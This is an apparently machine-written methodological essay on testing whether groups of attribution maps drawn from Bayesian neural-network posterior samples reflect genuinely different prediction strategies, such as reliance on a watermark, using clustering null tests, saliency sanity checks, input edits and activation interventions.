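Suppose an analyst draws 100 networks from an approximate posterior and uses each one to compute an attribution map of the same horse photograph. In 60 maps the most relevant pixels are in a watermark, and in the other 40 they are on the horse. The analyst concludes that the posterior has two modes, and that the networks in the mode with 60 percent of the probability use the watermark. This reasoning resembles how Bykov and colleagues first interpreted their seven groups of maps for an image of trousers.

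The conclusion combines several claims, any of which could be wrong on its own. The groups might be artifacts of the clustering algorithm or the attribution technique. They might be real but unrelated to how the networks respond to a watermark. Even if the networks follow two rules, the 60 percent may only reflect how often training produces one of them. An analyst with time for only one test should edit the photographs, because a strategy is defined by how the output responds to changes in the input.

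### What the samples represent

SWAG, the Laplace approximation, and MC dropout around one trained network can each represent only one mode, so they cannot provide evidence of two. MultiSWAG can represent several modes, but it gives each component equal weight. If six of its ten components rely on the watermark, about 60 percent of its samples will too, regardless of the evidence for each region. That figure is also only a rough estimate of how often training finds the watermark strategy, because six runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 30 to 85 percent. Drawing more samples from each component does not narrow this range.

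With Markov chains, the analyst can record each sample's group and compare the chains. Both rows of this invented table give a pooled share of 60 percent:

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark samples, chains agree | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Watermark samples, chains disagree | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

In the first row, R-hat for group membership would be close to 1, and 60 percent is a reasonable estimate of the posterior share, unless all four chains missed a region. In the second row, the groups may still be real, but the pooled share depends on where the chains started, and a fifth chain could change it a lot.

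### Copies of one function

Networks that fall into different groups by their weights or internal activations may still compute the same function. The simplest check is to compare their predicted probabilities on a large set of inputs, including the edited images used in the later tests. If two networks agree to within rounding error on every input, the analyst should treat them as one function. Before grouping networks by internal activations, the analyst has to align their units. Groups that disappear after alignment were only copies of the same function.

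Gradient maps are the same for every copy, but some other maps can differ. One common version of layer-wise relevance propagation adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to a unit's total input $z$ to avoid dividing by zero. The unit passes down a fraction $z/(z+\epsilon)$ of its relevance. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this fraction is 91 percent for $z=0.1$ and 99 percent for $z=1$. In a ReLU network, rescaling a unit's weights can change $z$ from 0.1 to 1 without changing the network's function, so two copies can have slightly different maps.

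Even when the solutions are not copies, their number is a poor measure of how different they are. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets. They varied the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern, separately or all together. For each pool, they counted the networks with nearly the best accuracy and measured how often those networks disagreed. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks near the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more.

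### Whether the maps form groups

K-means will divide even data with a single peak. Take points from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and ask for two groups. The algorithm cuts the data near zero and places the two centres at about

$$\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx\pm0.80 .$$

The difference between the groups then accounts for $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the variance, even though the distribution has only one peak. The average maps for the two halves would look clearly different, so a visible difference between averages is not evidence of separate groups.

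A comparison with single-peaked synthetic data shows how much separation to expect by chance:

1. Describe the maps by their first few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. One hundred maps of 784 pixels vary in at most 99 directions, which is too few to estimate how every pixel varies with every other.
2. Draw 999 synthetic sets of 100 maps from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.
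3. Repeat the whole analysis on each set, including the rescaling, the shrinking and the choice of the number of groups.
4. Count how many synthetic sets have groups at least as distinct as the real ones, measured for example by the size of the eigengap.

If 40 of the 999 synthetic sets match or exceed the real result, the p-value is $(40+1)/(999+1)=0.041$. If several hundred do, the analyst has no evidence of groups. A low p-value rules out a Gaussian but not every distribution with one peak, so the comparison is worth repeating with skewed or heavy-tailed synthetic data.

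Resampling tests whether the groups are stable. The analyst repeatedly clusters 80 of the 100 maps and checks whether pairs of maps that were together stay together. For groups of 60 and 40, a random pair is in the same group with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. Two unrelated groupings of these sizes would agree on about half the pairs, so 90 percent agreement is only 80 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Stability alone is not enough, because k-means will cut a long, narrow cloud with a single peak in nearly the same place every time.

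Counting islands in a t-SNE plot cannot replace these tests. Bykov and colleagues displayed their groups with t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours in the original data stay close. It adjusts the scale around each point to give every point a similar number of effective neighbours, so the size of an island and its distance from the others do not reliably reflect the original data. With a small neighbourhood setting, t-SNE can break one cloud into several islands. The analyst should plot synthetic single-peaked data with the same settings to see whether islands appear, and should cluster the maps instead of their positions on the plot.

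Islands can have a real cause. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used handwritten digits in which half the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. The network's maps for the zeros formed two islands, which Delzer and Bender interpret as classification by colour and classification by shape. The planted colour makes this plausible. However, each point is a different image explained by the same network, and the images in the two islands may differ in colour. Comparing maps of a single image across posterior samples avoids this problem, but then there is no known cause to check the islands against.

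Clustering can also miss a strategy. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, the clustering method that Bykov and colleagues adapted, on data whose smallest groups made up 1 percent of the images. They found that it performed poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex features. A rare strategy would cause the same difficulty. If only two of 100 sampled networks use it and the analyst connects each network's map to its five nearest neighbours, each of those two networks' maps must connect to at least four maps from outside the group. Finding one group is therefore weak evidence that there is only one strategy.

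### Whether the maps depend on the network

Some attribution techniques produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. Such a technique would make all posterior samples appear to share a strategy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. The second compares maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

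Gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer according to their effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Its maps barely changed even when no trained weights were left, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

After randomisation, integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the object, but the signs of the relevance values were scrambled. The outline can survive because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so a black background with a value of zero gets zero relevance from any network. Two networks can therefore appear to rely on the same object partly because both maps contain the image.

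A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021), questions what failing the test means. An ordinary digit image contains only the digit, so the maps from a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld added rectangles and circles to some digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in each case, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. They conclude that the test depends on the task and may be too weak to distinguish good techniques from bad ones.

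Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. One concerns structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two images are. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. The randomisation test treats low similarity as success, so pure noise gets an excellent score.

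The other objection is that randomising the upper layers should leave part of a faithful map unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of upper layers can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. On that second test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradient maps, although guided backpropagation did worse under randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how one draws the random weights.

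The test is still useful for finding techniques that ignore the network, but not for ranking the others. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends it to distributions of explanations, which should become more uncertain as more layers are randomised. If the spread of the sampled explanations stays the same, it probably does not come from anything the networks learned.

The experiment with digits and shapes also suggests a positive control. Before grouping posterior samples, an analyst can train some networks to use the watermark and others to use the horse, then run the whole analysis on both sets. If the analysis fails to separate networks known to use different rules, the groups it finds among posterior samples are weak evidence of different strategies.

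### Disagreement between attribution techniques

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six attribution techniques across four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction. Practitioners had no established way to resolve these disagreements. If gradient maps and occlusion maps divide the 100 networks into different groups, the grouping depends on the technique and is not yet evidence of a difference between the networks.

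Recent evaluations give no general ranking of explanation methods that would settle such disagreements. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses molecular models for which the correct attributions are known. Two explanation methods designed for graph networks mostly did no better than chance. Integrated gradients did much better, but in one molecule it assigned more relevance to a carbon atom outside the relevant group of atoms than to the nitrogen group inside it.

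Reliability also depends on the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared 17 kinds of map with a random one on photographs with known edited areas. With one detector of AI-generated images, no map located the edits better than the random one, but with another, 12 did. With the second detector, a simple edge map located the edits with an average precision of 0.38, compared with 0.17 for the random map. But altering the pixels that the edge map ranked highest had no clear advantage over altering random ones, so a map can highlight the right object without showing what the model uses.

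A map can even highlight a feature that isn't there. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on car pictures with a small white marker in one corner. On test images without the marker, the Grad-CAM map peaked at the marker's usual position 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a gradient map. The textbook counts this as an advantage of Grad-CAM because it reveals a shortcut that the image does not trigger, but it also means that relevance in a corner does not prove that anything there contributed to the answer.

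The measures for evaluating maps also have problems. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested classifiers of satellite images and found that, on two of three datasets, random maps scored better than every real technique on a measure of stability. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three common measures of faithfulness poorly predicted whether maps were useful in practice. Some measures favour certain techniques by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one measure checks whether the relevance values add up to the change in output, which several techniques guarantee by construction.

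*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria apply to an explanation that names one part of the input. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only that part is kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when that part is deleted, so a large fall is good.

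Suppose a photograph contains a horse and two copies of a watermark, and a network labels it "horse" with probability 0.9. Removing either watermark leaves the probability at 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0.1. Removing the horse lowers it to 0.6, whether one or both watermarks remain.

| Explanation | Fall if only this part remains | Fall if this part is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Left watermark | 0.3 | 0 |
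| Horse | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency favours the watermark and comprehensiveness favours the horse, but neither is wrong, because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion should be justified by the purpose of the explanation. For a claim about strategy, the natural choice is to make the change named in the claim, which means editing the input.

### Editing the inputs

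Before looking at the results, the analyst should write down which change will separate the groups and in which direction. Otherwise, trying enough changes will produce a difference by chance. If they test 20 unrelated parts of an image at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. The test should also use new images. A gradient map already measures how the output responds to small changes in the watermark, so editing the photograph that defined the groups partly repeats that measurement.

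Adding a feature is as informative as removing it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a coloured patch on some training pictures of dogs, then added it to test pictures of ships. A network that relies on the patch will tend to classify the ships as dogs. The researchers tested 17 shares of patched dog pictures, from none to all, to see how the dependence grew. Another option is to vary the feature's strength, as Delzer and Bender did with the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces. A response that grows steadily with opacity is more convincing than a response to a single, possibly unnatural edit.

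This kind of test can reveal differences between classifiers that their accuracy doesn't show. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that two accurate classifiers of whether a person wears glasses relied on different features, including different spurious ones. It also warns that the approach is less informative for inaccurate classifiers, whose mistakes often come from not having learned the task. So several posterior samples that perform poorly may all fail a diagnostic set such as HANS without sharing a strategy.

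Bykov and colleagues avoided measures that alter the input because those measures were designed for a single explanation per prediction. An analyst can test strategies without a new measure for distributions by making the same edit to the input for each sampled network and comparing the groups.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The analyst takes a new photograph of a horse with a watermark, which all 100 networks label "horse", and removes the watermark. The answer changes in 45 of the 60 networks in the watermark group and 4 of the 40 in the other group. The rates are 0.75 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.65. If the samples are independent, its standard error is

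$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{60}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{40}}\approx0.073,$$

and an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.51 to 0.79.

Samples from the same Markov chain are usually correlated, which makes this interval too narrow. Suppose that the 60 networks came from six chains and the 40 from four others, with ten samples per chain. If two samples from the same chain have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of $1+(10-1)\rho$. For $\rho=0.5$ the factor is 5.5, so the standard error rises to 0.17 and the interval now runs from 0.31 to 0.99. The 100 samples then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

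With only one chain in each group, the analyst could not estimate the uncertainty at all. Any two chains may differ somewhat, and measuring how much they differ within a group requires at least two chains from the same group. Dropout samples can be independent draws, but if they all come from one trained network, the smaller standard error applies only to that network and is not evidence that another training run would produce the same groups.

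A precise gap can still have the wrong explanation. Perhaps the networks in the first group are simply more sensitive to any damage to the picture. Two further edits test this:

| Edit | Changed answers, watermark group | Changed answers, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the watermark | 45 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Remove an equally large piece of background | 3 of 60 | 2 of 40 |
| Cover the horse | 18 of 60 | 34 of 40 |

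The second row shows that removing pixels rarely changes an answer by itself. The order of the groups reverses in the third row, so the pattern cannot be explained by one group being more sensitive in general. If removing a piece of background had instead changed 40 answers in the first group and 3 in the second, nearly all of the original gap would have come from a difference in sensitivity.

Networks may also answer differently because their thresholds differ, as with the sheep that Grinwald and colleagues pasted into a photograph. If removing the watermark lowers the log-odds of "horse" by 2 in every network, a network that starts at 1.5 changes its answer and one that starts at 3 does not. The analyst should therefore compare changes in log-odds as well as changes in answers.

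If removing the watermark changed answers at the same high rate in both groups, say 45 of 60 and 30 of 40, both groups would depend on the watermark despite their different maps, and the claim that only one of them does would be wrong. The difference between the rates would have a standard error of 0.09 with independent samples, so a true gap of up to about 0.17 would remain possible. The groups might also respond differently to some other edit. If both rates were near zero, the watermark might be irrelevant to both groups, or the horse might be enough for the correct answer without it. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a car would help to distinguish these cases.

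### Changing the internal feature

Removing the watermark from the image shows that the output depends on it, but not how the network represents it. A claim about mechanism needs an intervention inside the network. One method that Delzer and Bender tested first looks for a direction in the activations of one layer that corresponds to the watermark. It uses images of a single class, because otherwise the direction might also encode the difference between horses and other objects. Let $a$ be the activations for an image, and let $q$ be 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if not. The direction is

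$$v=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)},$$

which, for a label with only two values, is the average activation with a watermark minus the average without one. After scaling $v$ to length one, the method replaces the activations with

$$a'=a-v\,v^\top(a-z),$$

where $z$ is the average activation for images without a watermark. This resets the component along $v$ to its usual value and leaves the rest alone. For example, if $v=(1,0)$, $a=(3,4)$ and $z=(1,2)$, the result is $(1,4)$.

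If the direction carries the rule, resetting it should have much the same effect as removing the watermark from the image: answers should change often in the watermark group and rarely in the other. Resetting a random direction should change few answers in either group. The analyst has to find the direction in each network individually, because separately trained networks do not have matching units.

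Failure is harder to interpret here than in an input test. The answer may survive because the network stores the same information elsewhere. The direction may also overlap with one that represents the horse, so resetting it damages both. Delzer and Bender warn that this is especially likely with small datasets. Measuring accuracy on images without a watermark is a useful check, because resetting the direction should barely change their activations.

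Attribution scores for internal features also need this kind of check. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features, by directly changing each of 116 features of a language model's activations and measuring the effect. For a linear classifier of these features, SHAP's importance ranking correlated with the measured effects at 0.26. Its predictions of whether a feature would raise or lower the output had a correlation of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Changing the features at every token instead of only the last one weakened the match between SHAP's importance ranking and the measured effects, so the result also depends on which tokens are changed.

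### Repeating the analysis

A network's strategy should hold across images, so the analyst can repeat the grouping on other images, preferably selected at random, and check whether each network stays in the same group. With groups of 60 and 40 networks, about 52 percent would do so by chance. If the observed figure is close to that, the groups describe how the maps of particular images vary rather than differences between networks.

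Repeating the test with new seeds shows whether the result depends on a few training runs. Apicella and colleagues varied the sources of randomness separately, which helps identify what the groups depend on. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally had the least overlap between their most relevant features. On images, the sources had more similar effects. They compared explanations only when two networks predicted the same class, so that differences between explanations would not be due to different predictions. They caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

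Their results also indicate how many networks such a study needs. They estimated the share of networks that come close to the best accuracy, and the typical standard deviation of this estimate fell from 0.097 with 10 networks to 0.032 with 100. Ten networks may be enough to show that a strategy exists, but they give only a rough idea of how common it is.

Changing the prior tests whether each strategy's share of the posterior is robust. If a slightly wider prior changes the shares greatly, both strategies may still be real, but any statement of their shares has to specify the prior.

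### Which conclusions the evidence permits

| Evidence | Conclusion it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Maps differ more between networks than between repeated explanations of one network | Explanations vary | Whether the maps form groups and whether the outputs differ |
| Networks give different outputs for the same inputs | The networks compute distinct functions | Whether they follow different rules |
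| Groups respond differently to a stated edit, as predicted, on new images and with new seeds | The groups have distinct strategies with respect to that edit | Whether they belong to different modes and how probable each strategy is |
| After excluding copies, samples lie in separate regions of high posterior density, with low density on every path that researchers have found between them | The posterior probably has distinct modes | Whether the modes differ in strategy and whether an undiscovered path joins them |

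To claim that modes correspond to strategies, the analyst needs both kinds of evidence for the same networks and has to compare the grouping by mode with the grouping by strategy. The last row therefore does not build on the third. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 48 of 50 networks in one mode use the watermark and 12 of 50 in the other do. Guessing strategy from mode would be right for 86 of the 100 networks, whereas guessing "watermark" every time would be right for 60. Mode would predict strategy well, but 12 networks in the second mode would still use a different strategy from the other 38.
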